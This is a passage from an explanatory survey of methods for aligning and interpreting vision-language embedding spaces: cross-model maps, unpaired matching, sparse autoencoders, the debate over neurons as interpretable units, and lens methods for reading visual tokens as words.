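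According to Li and colleagues, the nearest 10 words are mostly synonyms and grammatical forms, while the nearest 100 correspond to a broad class of meaning. The gap between 64% and one in twenty therefore fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that vision and language models agree better on broad categories than on detail. Some concepts were also much easier to convert than others. The table gives the share with the right word among the nearest 100, for ResNet-152 and OPT-30B:

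| Property | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion of the concept's image vectors | 70.5% | 63.4% | 58.4% |
| Dispersion of the word's vectors across sentences | 67.6% | 65.1% | 43.7% |
| Meanings of the word (one, two or three, four or more) | 57.2% | 39.6% | 25.4% |
| Frequency of the word | 64.0% | 56.1% | 24.7% |

Dispersion is the average cosine distance between a concept's individual vectors. It matters for a word such as "crane" because averaging over sentences about birds and sentences about building sites gives a vector that fits neither meaning. Common words often have several meanings, so the last two rows may partly reflect the same problem. Image dispersion had no consistent effect for SegFormer, the third family of vision models.

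The map also works roughly for verbs. In a smaller test with 1,690 candidate words, a map fitted only on nouns placed the right verb among the nearest 100 candidates for 61.2% of verbs, compared with less than 8% by chance, but it never ranked the right verb first. Every test used averages over many images, so the results don't show how well the map would convert the vector for a single photograph.

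### Borrowing words from CLIP

Li and colleagues could read their converted vectors because they knew which word had produced each vector in the target space. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found a way to get names without collecting any captions. They passed the same images through a vision model trained without text and through CLIP's image encoder, then fitted one linear layer by least squares:

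minimise the average of ‖Wᵀf(x) + b − c(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the first model's vector for image x, and c(x) is CLIP's. To look for a concept such as "red food", they encoded the phrase with CLIP's text encoder and measured the cosine between the resulting vector and each converted image vector. The comparison makes sense because CLIP learned to give matching images and texts vectors that point in similar directions.

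The converted models had about 25 million weights each and were trained only on ImageNet. One kind, trained without any labels, sorted images into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. Most of the models were better at naming colours than the CLIP model that supplied the words. Most were barely above chance at recognising written digits, perhaps because telling digits apart helps little with ImageNet's photographs.

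Moayeri and colleagues also turned vectors into words. An image classifier has one vector for each class, which it compares with the vectors of images. They converted these class vectors into CLIP's space, then produced one word for each using a method that steers the language model GPT-2 towards a CLIP vector. People shown a collage of a class's images judged its word relevant for 92–95% of classes, depending on the classifier. This test is easier than picking the right word out of 79,059, because a general word such as "animal" could count as relevant.

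Names obtained this way inherit CLIP's vocabulary and errors. The linear layer learns only to predict CLIP's vectors, so a distinction that CLIP doesn't make is likely to disappear in the conversion. If the original model separates two kinds of bark and CLIP doesn't, both will get the same name. CLIP's text encoder also often ignores negation, so a search for "a dog, not on a beach" may return dogs on beaches. Moayeri and colleagues avoided this by encoding "dog" and "on the beach" separately and requiring a low similarity to the second phrase. A wrong name may come from an error in the original model, the linear layer or CLIP, and the name alone doesn't show which.

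### One map for images and text

CLIP's vectors can be converted into those of a similar model. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) paired CLIP with other models trained to match images with texts, such as SigLIP and FLAVA. They passed the same images through both models in each pair and solved the Procrustes problem to map one model's image vectors onto the other's. On photographs of pets, the cosine between converted vectors and their targets rose from near zero to about 0.8–0.9.

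The same map also worked for text, although the researchers had used no text to fit it. This is surprising because of the modality gap: in such models, image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions, so a map that fits one region could go wrong in the other. Gupta and colleagues explain the result with an argument about similarity scores. Let f and g be the first model's image and text encoders, and f′ and g′ the second model's. Suppose that both models give the same score to every image-text pair, and that f′(x) = Qf(x) for every image. Then

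f(x) · g(y) = f′(x) · g′(y) = Qf(x) · g′(y) = f(x) · Qᵀg′(y)

If the images vary in every direction of the space, this can hold for all of them only if g(y) = Qᵀg′(y), which means g′(y) = Qg(y). The text vectors therefore need the same rotation as the image vectors. With an unrestricted linear map A, the same steps give g′(y) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹g(y), so the text vectors generally need a different map from the image vectors. In the experiments, unrestricted maps matched the images more closely than the rotation but transferred poorly to text.

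Images from 10 to 15 classes were enough to fit a good rotation. But both models already related images to text before the conversion, so this result doesn't show that a vision model can be connected to a language model. The tests also mostly involved sorting images into classes, and Gupta and colleagues don't claim that the conversion helps retrieve finer details.

### Describing vectors by their similarity to anchors

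Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid fitting a map altogether. They choose k reference items, called anchors, and replace each vector x with its cosines to the anchors' vectors:

r(x) = ( cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₖ) )

Rotating or rescaling a model's whole space changes none of these cosines, so two models whose spaces differ only in these ways produce identical lists, even if their original vectors have different lengths. In one experiment, researchers used 300 anchor words to compare two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. Replacing the original vectors with lists of cosines raised the average cosine between the two representations of the same word from 0.01 to 0.86.

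They also trained a classifier on English product reviews and used it with a language model trained on Spanish. It scored 82.8 out of 100 on Spanish reviews with anchors and 43.7 without them. The Spanish anchors were translations of the English ones, so the method still depends on known pairs.

Those experiments convert text to text or images to images. *ASIF* (2022) connects images with text by using captioned photographs as anchors. It represents an image as a list of similarities to the anchor photographs and a sentence as a list of similarities to their captions, so the two lists can be compared directly. With no training and up to 250 times fewer image-text pairs than earlier systems, ASIF classified images about as accurately as CLIP. People can partly read these lists because each number is a similarity to a photograph they can look at, but a high similarity to a photograph of a squirrel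 on a bench in autumn light might come from the squirrel, the bench or the light.

### When distances alone are enough

Suppose nobody knows which vectors in two models correspond. The first model places "squirrel", "rabbit" and "bus" on a circle at 0, 50 and 170 degrees, and the second has three unlabelled vectors at 90, 140 and 260 degrees. In the first model, the angles are 50 degrees between "squirrel" and "rabbit", 120 between "rabbit" and "bus", and 170 between "squirrel" and "bus". The second model has the same three angles, and only one matching preserves them. The vector at 140 degrees must be "rabbit", because it is the only one that is 50 degrees from one vector and 120 from the other. "Squirrel" is then at 90 degrees and "bus" at 260, so the second model's vectors are the first model's rotated by 90 degrees.

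If every pair of concepts is instead 120 degrees apart in both models, all six possible matchings fit perfectly, and more computing power can't identify the right one. That requires outside information, such as one or two known pairs. Real models are usually between these extremes. If the angles were 118, 120 and 122 degrees, the right matching would fit best as long as the angles were identical in both models, but a small difference between the models could make a wrong one fit better.

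Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, applied this idea to vision and language models. Let Dᵢⱼ be the distance between classes i and j in the vision model, and Eᵢⱼ the distance between class names i and j in the language model. In a simple form, the task is to find the reordering π that minimises

Σᵢⱼ ( Dᵢⱼ − E_π(i)π(j) )²

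Ten classes allow 3,628,800 orderings, few enough to check them all. With DINOv2, 80% of matches were correct on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and 100% were correct on CINIC-10, which has the same classes. Random matching would get 10% right. Accuracy depended on finding the best ordering. In one comparison, three faster methods that rarely or never found it matched only 19–38% of classes correctly.

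The researchers then stopped assuming that the images were already sorted. They grouped the CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters without labels and matched the clusters to the ten class names. This method classified up to 51.1% of the images correctly. For larger problems, they used the true pairs to pick out classes with similar arrangements in both models, so those results are best cases. Matching was often accurate below about 40 classes and worse above that, and the computing time grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of classes.

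### Translating whole spaces without pairs

Matching a fixed list of items doesn't provide a way to convert new ones. For that, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained two networks, F₁ from model A's space to model B's and F₂ in the opposite direction. One part of the training loss requires that a round trip ends where it began:

average of ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + average of ‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖²

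This cycle-consistency loss is not enough alone, because rotating every vector by an arbitrary angle and then rotating it back also satisfies it. Another network therefore learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translators learn to produce vectors that it classifies as real. Another loss term penalizes changes in the similarities between vectors during translation.

The vec2vec system converts vectors between models that turn a text into a single vector. It learned from a million texts for one model and a million different texts for the other. Among 8,192 candidates, the translated vector was closest to the right one for 82–100% of texts, depending on the two models. Removing either the cycle-consistency loss or the similarity term reduced this to zero for the models tested. Translations involving CLIP were much less reliable, at 0–35% into CLIP's space and 0–72%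 out of it. The researchers used only CLIP's text vectors, so these results don't show that the method can convert images into text.

GeoWarP, the method in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), aligns image vectors with text vectors. It estimates which images and texts belong together, finds the rotation that best aligns the matched vectors (the Procrustes problem), uses the rotated vectors to improve the matches, and repeats. On photographs and captions from COCO, an average of 15.4% of texts ranked above an image's true caption, compared with 50% by chance and 0.06% for CLIP, which, unlike GeoWarP, learned from known pairs. GeoWarP worked better for models whose spaces were already more similar.

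In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) made the search far more reliable by using several models at once. They ran seven vision models or variants on the same images, joined the seven vectors for each image end to end, and compressed the result to 768 numbers. They did the same for texts with three language models, then looked for a single rotation between the two pooled spaces. Ordinary Procrustes can connect each model to its own pool, since we know which vectors come from the same image or text.

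Pairing seven vision models with three language models, with five runs per pair, gives 105 fits. A fit failed if more than 5% of texts ranked above the true caption. The table's last column shows how often the top-ranked caption was correct in a test with 1,000 Flickr photographs and 5,000 captions.

| Method | Image-text pairs used | Texts ranked above the true caption | Failed fits | Top caption correct |
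|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0 | 47.8% | 105 | 0.1% |
| GeoWarP | 0 | 14.6% | 68 | 6.2% |
| Pooled models | 0 | 1.0% | 0 | 22.0% |
| Procrustes with known pairs | 41,391 | 0.4% | 0 | 36.0% |

Pooling probably helps because the peculiarities of individual models partly cancel out. The pooled image and text spaces had a CKA similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.48–0.68 for pairs of individual vision and language models. The remaining error of 1% would still put about 400 wrong captions ahead of the right one in a collection of 40,000.

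The images and texts in these tests were also more closely matched than "unpaired" implies. They came from separate halves of COCO, so no image had its own caption in the text half, but both halves covered the same mix of everyday scenes. On radiology images, including X-rays, and on molecules with written descriptions, the pooled method performed at chance. Procrustes with known pairs did much better, ranking 15% and 5.6% of texts above the right one, respectively, so the spaces did share usable structure. But wrong rotations fitted the unpaired data better than the rotations learned from pairs, so a longer search for the best fit would not have helped.

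These results bear on a philosophical dispute. As Li and colleagues describe it, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a system trained on text and photographs with nothing to connect them, and argued that it could not learn which words refer to what is in the pictures. Li and colleagues replied that the argument fails if the text and image spaces can be aligned with little or no supervision. Every unpaired method they tried in 2024 failed. Later successes strengthen their reply for everyday objects, though finding the right caption for 22% of photographs shows only a modest ability to connect words to what they refer to.

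### When a converted vector becomes readable

Jha and colleagues showed that translating vectors into another model's space can help recover information about the original text. They took vectors of 50 company emails, treated the model that had produced them as unknown, and translated them into the space of a model for which they had a decoder that turns vectors back into text. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the decoded text revealed information about up to 80% of the emails. One email asking for approval of an expense report was decoded as a garbled sentence about an upcoming expense statement.

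Converting a vector into another model's space makes it readable only if that space already has words attached, whether through a text encoder, a decoder or a list of vectors with known words. Without the second model's decoder, the translation of the email vectors would have been just as accurate, but nobody would have learned what the emails were about. Similarly, converting DINOv2's vectors into those of another image-only model leaves them unreadable. The available words also limit what anyone can read, because a search for the nearest word always returns one, even if no word in the target space names the original model's concept.

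## Can a shared space be split into parts that each have a name?

A single word is often a poor label for a whole vector, because one vector can represent a squirrel, the bench it sits on and the autumn light together. So researchers have looked for smaller units that each stand for one thing. They began with single neurons, and later trained separate networks to find meaningful directions in the space. In late 2026, researchers began to dispute whether those networks had been necessary.

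### One neuron for a picture and a word

A neuron is a single number that a layer computes by passing a weighted sum of its inputs through a simple non-linear function. In 2021 Goh, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to one subject in very different forms. The best-known example responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider". A shared neuron makes sense because CLIP learned from captions, which use much the same words for all three.

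The same ability led CLIP to misclassify a photograph of an apple as an iPod when the researchers attached a paper label reading "iPod" to the apple. A neuron that responds to both a thing and its written name can have an accurate label, but its activity doesn't show which of the two is in the picture.

### Why one neuron can seem to have several meanings

Many neurons are harder to name. One in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The most popular explanation for them has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

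Superposition is possible because large spaces have room for many directions that are almost at right angles. In a space of 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.036 in size. Suppose that each concept i has a direction dᵢ of length 1 and that an input contains it with strength zᵢ. The vector is then x = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, and multiplying it by dᵢ gives

dᵢ · x = zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)

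The sum on the right is interference from the other concepts. With 20 other concepts present at strength 1, it is typically about 0.16, so zᵢ is still easy to read. With 400, it would be about 0.72. A network could therefore store thousands of concepts in 768 dimensions if each input contained only a few of them, but most neurons would take part in many concepts.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Suppose a squirrel raises the activations of two neurons equally, while snow raises the first and lowers the second. The first neuron responds to both concepts because their directions don't line up with the neurons' axes. But this isn't superposition, since two concepts fit in two dimensions.

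There is little reason to expect the individual numbers in CLIP's joint image and text vectors to match concepts people can name. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every score unchanged, so CLIP's loss gives no special role to any single number in the final vectors. Finding nameable parts therefore requires searching for directions in the space.

### Rewriting a vector as a short sum

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that performs this search. It approximates each vector as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary, which usually has several times more directions than the space has dimensions:

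x̂ = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ, with zᵢ ≥ 0

An encoder computes the coefficients zᵢ from x, typically with one linear layer that sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions together to reduce

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second favours descriptions with small coefficients, and in practice most of them become zero.

For example, suppose vectors have three numbers and the dictionary has four directions, squirrel (1, 0, 0), bench (0, 1, 0), snow (0, 0, 1) and red (0.6, 0, 0.8). A photograph of a red bench has the vector (1.2, 1.0, 1.7). A mixture of 1.2 squirrel, 1.0 bench and 1.7 snow rebuilds it exactly, but the picture contains no squirrel or snow. A mixture of 2.0 red and 1.0 bench gives (1.2, 1.0, 1.6), with a squared error of 0.01. At λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.39 for the exact mixture and 0.31 for red and bench, so training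 favours red and bench, which matches the picture. At λ = 0.001 the exact mixture has the lower loss, so the concepts found depend partly on how strongly the researchers' choice of λ favours short sums.

Many recent versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest coefficients. Either way, training uses no labels, and someone still has to name the directions.

### Which directions can be found again?

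If a dictionary describes the model rather than an accident of the dictionary's training, a second training run should find the same directions. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this on four vision-language models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 vectors of COCO photographs and captions from each model. To compare two dictionaries, they paired the directions one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity within pairs.

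Five runs on SigLIP2, each with 4,096 directions, had an average stability of only 0.16. Two random dictionaries of this size in 768 dimensions would score a little over 0.1, because each direction has thousands of candidates to pair with. But stability was 0.92 among the 512 directions with the most energy in each run. A direction's energy is the average size of its coefficient, and about 512 directions accounted for 99% of the total.

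The stable directions stood for things like "red" or "two women". Many of the unstable ones also made sense, and stood for things like yaks or Valentine's Day hearts. These subjects are rare in COCO, so their directions contribute little to the loss, and each run finds a different selection of them. This is a problem for anyone who wants a full list of a model's concepts, since the specific ones are the least reproducible. The high-energy directions stayed largely the same when the training data was changed from five images per text to five texts per image. However, this change did not alter the subject matter, and "yak" might well be a high-energy direction in a collection of farm photographs.

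### Two regions in one space

Papadimitriou and colleagues also calculated what share of each direction's energy came from images. For most directions the share was near 1 or near 0, so each was active almost only for images or almost only for captions. This is surprising because all four models are supposed to relate the two.

Part of the reason is the modality gap. Image vectors and text vectors each keep to a narrow cone of their own, so two unrelated photographs can be closer together than a photograph and its own caption. CLIP's loss allows this because it depends on comparisons. If we add a fixed vector m to every text vector, the score of image i with text j becomes

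aᵢ · (bⱼ + m) = aᵢ · bⱼ + aᵢ · m

The extra term, aᵢ · m, is the same for every text, so the right caption still ranks first for image i. If it is also the same for every image, the ranking of images for a given text doesn't change either. Apart from the effects of rescaling vectors to equal length, the loss doesn't penalize such an offset.

The gap between images and texts doesn't fully explain why directions are used mainly for one or the other, because many of these directions were nearly at right angles to the gap. Papadimitriou and colleagues trace the one-sided use to the rule that keeps only the largest coefficients. Suppose photographs of surfing get a value of 0.5 for a "surfing" direction, captions about surfing get 0.3, and the cutoff is 0.4. The direction will then appear to be about photographs only, even though both kinds of input point partly along it.

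To find out how one-sided directions still connect images with texts, the researchers defined a bridge score for each pair of directions:

Bᵢⱼ = average of ( zᵢ for the image × zⱼ for its caption ) × ( dᵢ · dⱼ )

The score is high if direction i is active in images whose captions activate direction j and the two directions point a similar way. If the average product of the coefficients is 0.3 and the cosine is 0.4, the score is 0.12. This definition is natural because the scores of all pairs add up to the average similarity between rebuilt image vectors and the rebuilt vectors of their captions. One visual direction for surfboards had bridges to a cluster of directions for related descriptions.

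Two directions that are active for nearly every image and nearly every caption can have a high bridge score without helping to tell the right caption from a wrong one. A high score is therefore a reason to examine a pair, but it doesn't show that the model needs that pair.

### Shared directions and the closing of the gap

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, disagree that pairs of one-sided directions do the connecting. They argue that an ordinary sparse autoencoder often misses directions that images and texts share. Their starting point is that a truly shared concept should have the same average squared coefficient in both, which they call the Iso-Energy Assumption. They added a small reward to the training loss:

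L = L_SAE − β × average cosine( z_image, z_caption )

Here z_image and z_caption are the full lists of coefficients for a matching pair, and β is about 0.0001. If the photograph uses a "surfboard picture" direction and the caption a "surfing text" direction, no direction has a nonzero coefficient in both lists, so the cosine is 0. The cosine rises if both use the same "surfing" direction.

Since the reward favours shared directions, it might create them where none exist. The researchers tested this on artificial data with known concepts. When images and texts shared directions, the ordinary autoencoder recovered the pattern of their use with an accuracy of 0.29, while the modified one reached 0.52. When each concept had different directions in images and in texts, both reached about 0.82, so the reward did no visible harm.

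They then trained both kinds of autoencoder on a million vectors from each of six models, with 20 directions per vector. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the ordinary autoencoder and the second is for the modified one. The alignment ratio compares how much shared and one-sided directions contribute to the match between images and captions. The last column gives the drop in recall, which measures how well a model finds the matching item, after they removed all one-sided directions.

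| Model | Variance rebuilt | Alignment ratio | Drop in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 0.859 / 0.837 | 0.33 / 4.23 | 0.224 / 0.125 |
| CLIP, larger | 0.793 / 0.787 | 1.57 / 4.09 | 0.039 / 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 0.754 / 0.742 | 4.07 / 16.02 | 0.037 / 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 0.755 / 0.747 | 8.74 / 16.58 | 0.001 / 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.788 / 0.784 | 1.37 / 2.18 | 0.023 / 0.006 |
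| SigLIP2 | 0.884 / 0.885 | 0.71 / 1.48 | 0.007 / −0.006 |

In the modified dictionaries, most directions were shared and had moderate energy. A few one-sided directions had very high energy and acted much like the constant offset m. Other one-sided directions represented details specific to images or to text, such as bad cropping in pictures or patterns typical of names in text. Removing all the one-sided directions made the image and text regions merge almost completely. Earlier attempts to merge the regions had shifted the average image vector onto the average text vector, but this left the regions distinguishable and made retrieval worse.

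A short calculation explains why the removal can be harmless. Write an image vector as ω + γ and a text vector as ω′ + γ′, where γ and γ′ contain the shared concepts. If ω and ω′ are at right angles to each other and to the shared part, then

(ω + γ) · (ω′ + γ′) = γ · γ′

The one-sided parts contribute nothing to the score. Real models meet this condition only roughly. Dhimoïla and colleagues write that closing the gap doesn't harm performance. That fits five of the six models, but the smaller CLIP drops by 0.125, which is not negligible. The experiments also use rebuilt vectors, which omit 11–26% of the variance, so they can't show whether the missing part matters for matching.

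The shared directions are useful for searches that combine an image with text. To search for a sapphire, one can add the text vector for "is not red but blue" to the vector of a photograph of a ruby. The result normally resembles neither a real image vector nor a real text vector. Adding only the part of the text vector that lies along the shared directions brought the queries closer to real image vectors. A score for how far the queries lie outside the normal range fell from 0.97 to 0.77 for the smaller CLIP and from 0.99 to 0.61 for SigLIP2.

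Both groups' dictionaries can accurately describe the same vectors. The ordinary and modified autoencoders rebuild them about equally well, so we can't use reconstruction quality to tell whether CLIP has one concept of surfing or two linked ones. The dictionary with shared directions is simpler and predicts what happens when the one-sided directions are removed, which is a good reason to prefer it, but its autoencoder was trained with an extra reward for producing shared directions.

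### Where the names come from

Researchers usually name a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Papadimitriou and colleagues built an online tool that shows these inputs for each direction. The method doesn't require choosing a vocabulary in advance, but the strongest examples may be a narrow sample of what activates the direction. For example, a direction whose top images all show surfboards might also be weakly activated by ironing boards.

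SpLiCE, which Bhalla and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses words as its dictionary, so the parts don't have to be named afterwards. It encodes a large list of common words with CLIP's text encoder and then describes an image vector as a weighted sum of a few of the resulting text vectors. Like the search for the nearest word, it is limited to the available words, so a concept without a word either disappears or turns up as a mixture of other concepts. It also has to compensate for the modality gap, since it builds image vectors out of text vectors.

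In 2024, Parekh and colleagues decomposed the token representations of a language model that receives visual tokens into a learned dictionary of directions. They described each direction both by the images that activate it and by the words the language model relates it to. If the images show dogs on grass and the words are "dog" and "lawn", the two descriptions support each other.

In *VL-SAE*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted one list of concepts for both images and texts. If researchers train a separate autoencoder for each, concept 17 might mean "squirrel" in one and "bus" in the other, so the two lists can't be compared. VL-SAE therefore has a single encoder for both and two decoders, one to rebuild image vectors and one to rebuild text vectors. The decoders can account for the differences between the image and text regions, so the coefficients don't need to encode them.

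The encoder measures the distance between a vector x and the weights wᵢ of concept i after rescaling both to length 1:

g(x, wᵢ) = √( 2 − 2 cos(x, wᵢ) )

The concept's coefficient is 2 − g, and VL-SAE keeps the k largest. Because g is an ordinary distance, it obeys the triangle inequality, so for an image vector v and a text vector t

| g(v, wᵢ) − g(t, wᵢ) | ≤ g(v, t)

An image and a text that lie close together must therefore get similar coefficients for every concept, but the coefficients can differ more as the cosine similarity falls. At a cosine of 0.9, they can differ by at most 0.45. At 0.3, which is ordinary for a photograph and its caption in CLIP, they can differ by as much as 1.18 out of a possible 2, and keeping only the k largest coefficients may leave the image and the text with different concepts.

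Chat models such as LLaVA were never trained to give matching images and texts a high cosine similarity, so Shen and colleagues first average the vectors of all image tokens and of all text tokens, then train another autoencoder to move matching averages closer together. They report that the resulting concepts are better than those of earlier autoencoders. They also report that strengthening the agreement between image and text concepts improved CLIP-style classification and reduced false statements about images in chat models. However, because LLaVA's concepts describe vectors after the extra alignment step, some of the agreement between them may come from that step rather than from LLaVA.

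All these names describe when a direction is active, but they may not describe what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. One neuron promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention "John". Judging by those inputs, the neuron seems to combine two unrelated subjects, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

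### Were the dictionaries necessary?

Learned dictionaries became popular because neurons seemed unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this impression was mistaken. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the multimodal neurons in CLIP and some of the standard examples of superposition. He now thinks neurons are the natural units, and that researchers should study them directly instead of training a second network to approximate the first.

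Part of Cammarata's case rests on InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers had found the well-known polysemantic neurons. Almost no neuron in its last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of capacity, the smaller versions should have mixed unrelated concepts the most.

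Cammarata also reinterprets the old examples. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now attributes the neuron for cats and cars to a V shape they share. In another example, where a network seemed to store its representation of a car among neurons for dogs and recover it later, he found that no later neuron recovers it.

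Cammarata's preliminary figures for language models come from Qwen3-32B. He counts the positive and negative side of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. He explains much of the remainder as neurons that expanded from their original job to related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one counts weak activity and on what one considers a single job. Some of the dispute is therefore about definitions, since a neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" appears to have two meanings unless we know its history.

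The same news report records several objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the work stretches the meaning of "readable" too far. All three were responding to an informal essay, before Goodfire published its measurements.

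In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model, which sends each token through only some of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the 92.2% of expert neurons that were least active at each moment raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The team then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but this test was fairly easy because the passages were compared with random text. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activity with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The team acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

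*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the switching-off test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But because larger models have many more neurons, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear name, nobody could read a list of 286,000 names for one token. The result does not show whether the names would be right, since inneratom-ai had not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

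Shone and Dunlap provide independent support for using neurons as the parts. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that selected neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions, can score well on common quality measures even when the network they describe has random weights, so good scores don't show that the directions reflect anything the network learned.

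Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, dictionaries may still be necessary for the spaces shared by vision and language, because the vectors that CLIP compares and the visual tokens that a connector produces are not lists of neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, makes a similar distinction within language models. She expects no superposition in the neurons, because interference would make their computations too noisy, but does expect it in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its results and where space is scarcer.

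Neurons might nevertheless supply the dictionary. As Shone and Dunlap describe it, each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its current activity. This has the same form as zᵢdᵢ in a sparse autoencoder, except that the model itself learned the direction. Attention also adds to the stream, so neurons account for only part of the vector. Each list of neurons also belongs to one model, so nothing pairs a squirrel neuron in a vision encoder with its counterpart in a language model. A shared dictionary such as VL-SAE's instead describes both the image and the sentence with coefficients on the same list.

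## Can the image vectors inside a language model be read as words?

Every entry in a language model's vocabulary has a vector in the embedding table and usually another in the unembedding matrix, which converts a last-layer vector into a score for each possible next token. Researchers can therefore label an image patch with the vocabulary entries whose vectors are most similar to the patch's visual token, without training a sparse autoencoder or any other network.

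Early attempts to read image vectors as words had little success. Krojer and colleagues trace the belief that visual tokens rarely resemble words to studies such as one from 2021 by Mokady and colleagues, who showed only selected examples from one or two models. In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues examined a system like the one that captioned the squirrel, in which a single matrix joined BEiT to GPT-J. They could not decode the matrix's outputs directly into words about the image, and concluded that the translation from vision to language happens deeper in the language model. More recent measurements suggest that whether visual tokens resemble words depends heavily on which word vectors one compares them with.

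### Three lenses in one scheme

A lens labels a vector by comparing it with vectors that already have words attached. Let h be the vector to label and r₁, r₂, … the reference vectors, each with a description. The lens computes a score for every reference vector,

sⱼ = f(h, rⱼ)

and returns the descriptions of the k highest scorers. Krojer and colleagues use this scheme to compare two older lenses with their own, LatentLens:

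| Lens | Reference vectors | Similarity f | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | rows of the embedding table | cosine | vocabulary entries |
| Logit lens | rows of the unembedding matrix | inner product | vocabulary entries |
| LatentLens | vectors of words inside captions, from eight layers | cosine | a word in its caption |

The embedding lens is the obvious method to try first, because visual tokens enter the language model at the same place as word embeddings. The logit lens, from a 2020 blog post, shows what the model would predict next if the remaining layers did nothing.

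Both older lenses can return only vocabulary entries, many of which are word fragments. They also use the same reference vectors at every layer, although context changes a word's vector from layer to layer. LatentLens therefore takes its reference vectors from words that the model has processed in context.

Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million captions through each language model. The captions come from Visual Genome, a collection of short descriptions of regions in photographs. At each of eight layers, the team stored up to 20 vectors per vocabulary entry. This required no training and took about two hours on a graphics processor and 26 gigabytes of storage per model. A visual token from one layer can match a caption word from any of the eight layers.

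### One patch of a clock tower

Let h be the vector for a patch that shows part of a clock tower. The embedding lens scores each vocabulary entry by the cosine between h and that entry's row of the embedding table. The logit lens uses the inner product of h with the entry's row of the unembedding matrix. Each lens returns the five highest-scoring entries. In the paper's example of a church tower, the logit lens produced some sensible words, but only at a late layer.

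LatentLens instead compares h with the stored caption vectors. It found close matches for the tower at all layers, such as the vector for "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so the vector for "clocks" can hold information about the words before it, such as "large tower", but not about any words after it. When the best match is a piece of a word, LatentLens can use the caption to complete the word, for example by joining "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry".

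Krojer and colleagues also published the labels for 20 randomly chosen patches. Three of them show how much the lenses can differ:

| Models and layer | LatentLens | Embedding lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo with CLIP, layer 16 | "older man sitting on wooden bench" | him, men, Boys | minority, mostly, oya |
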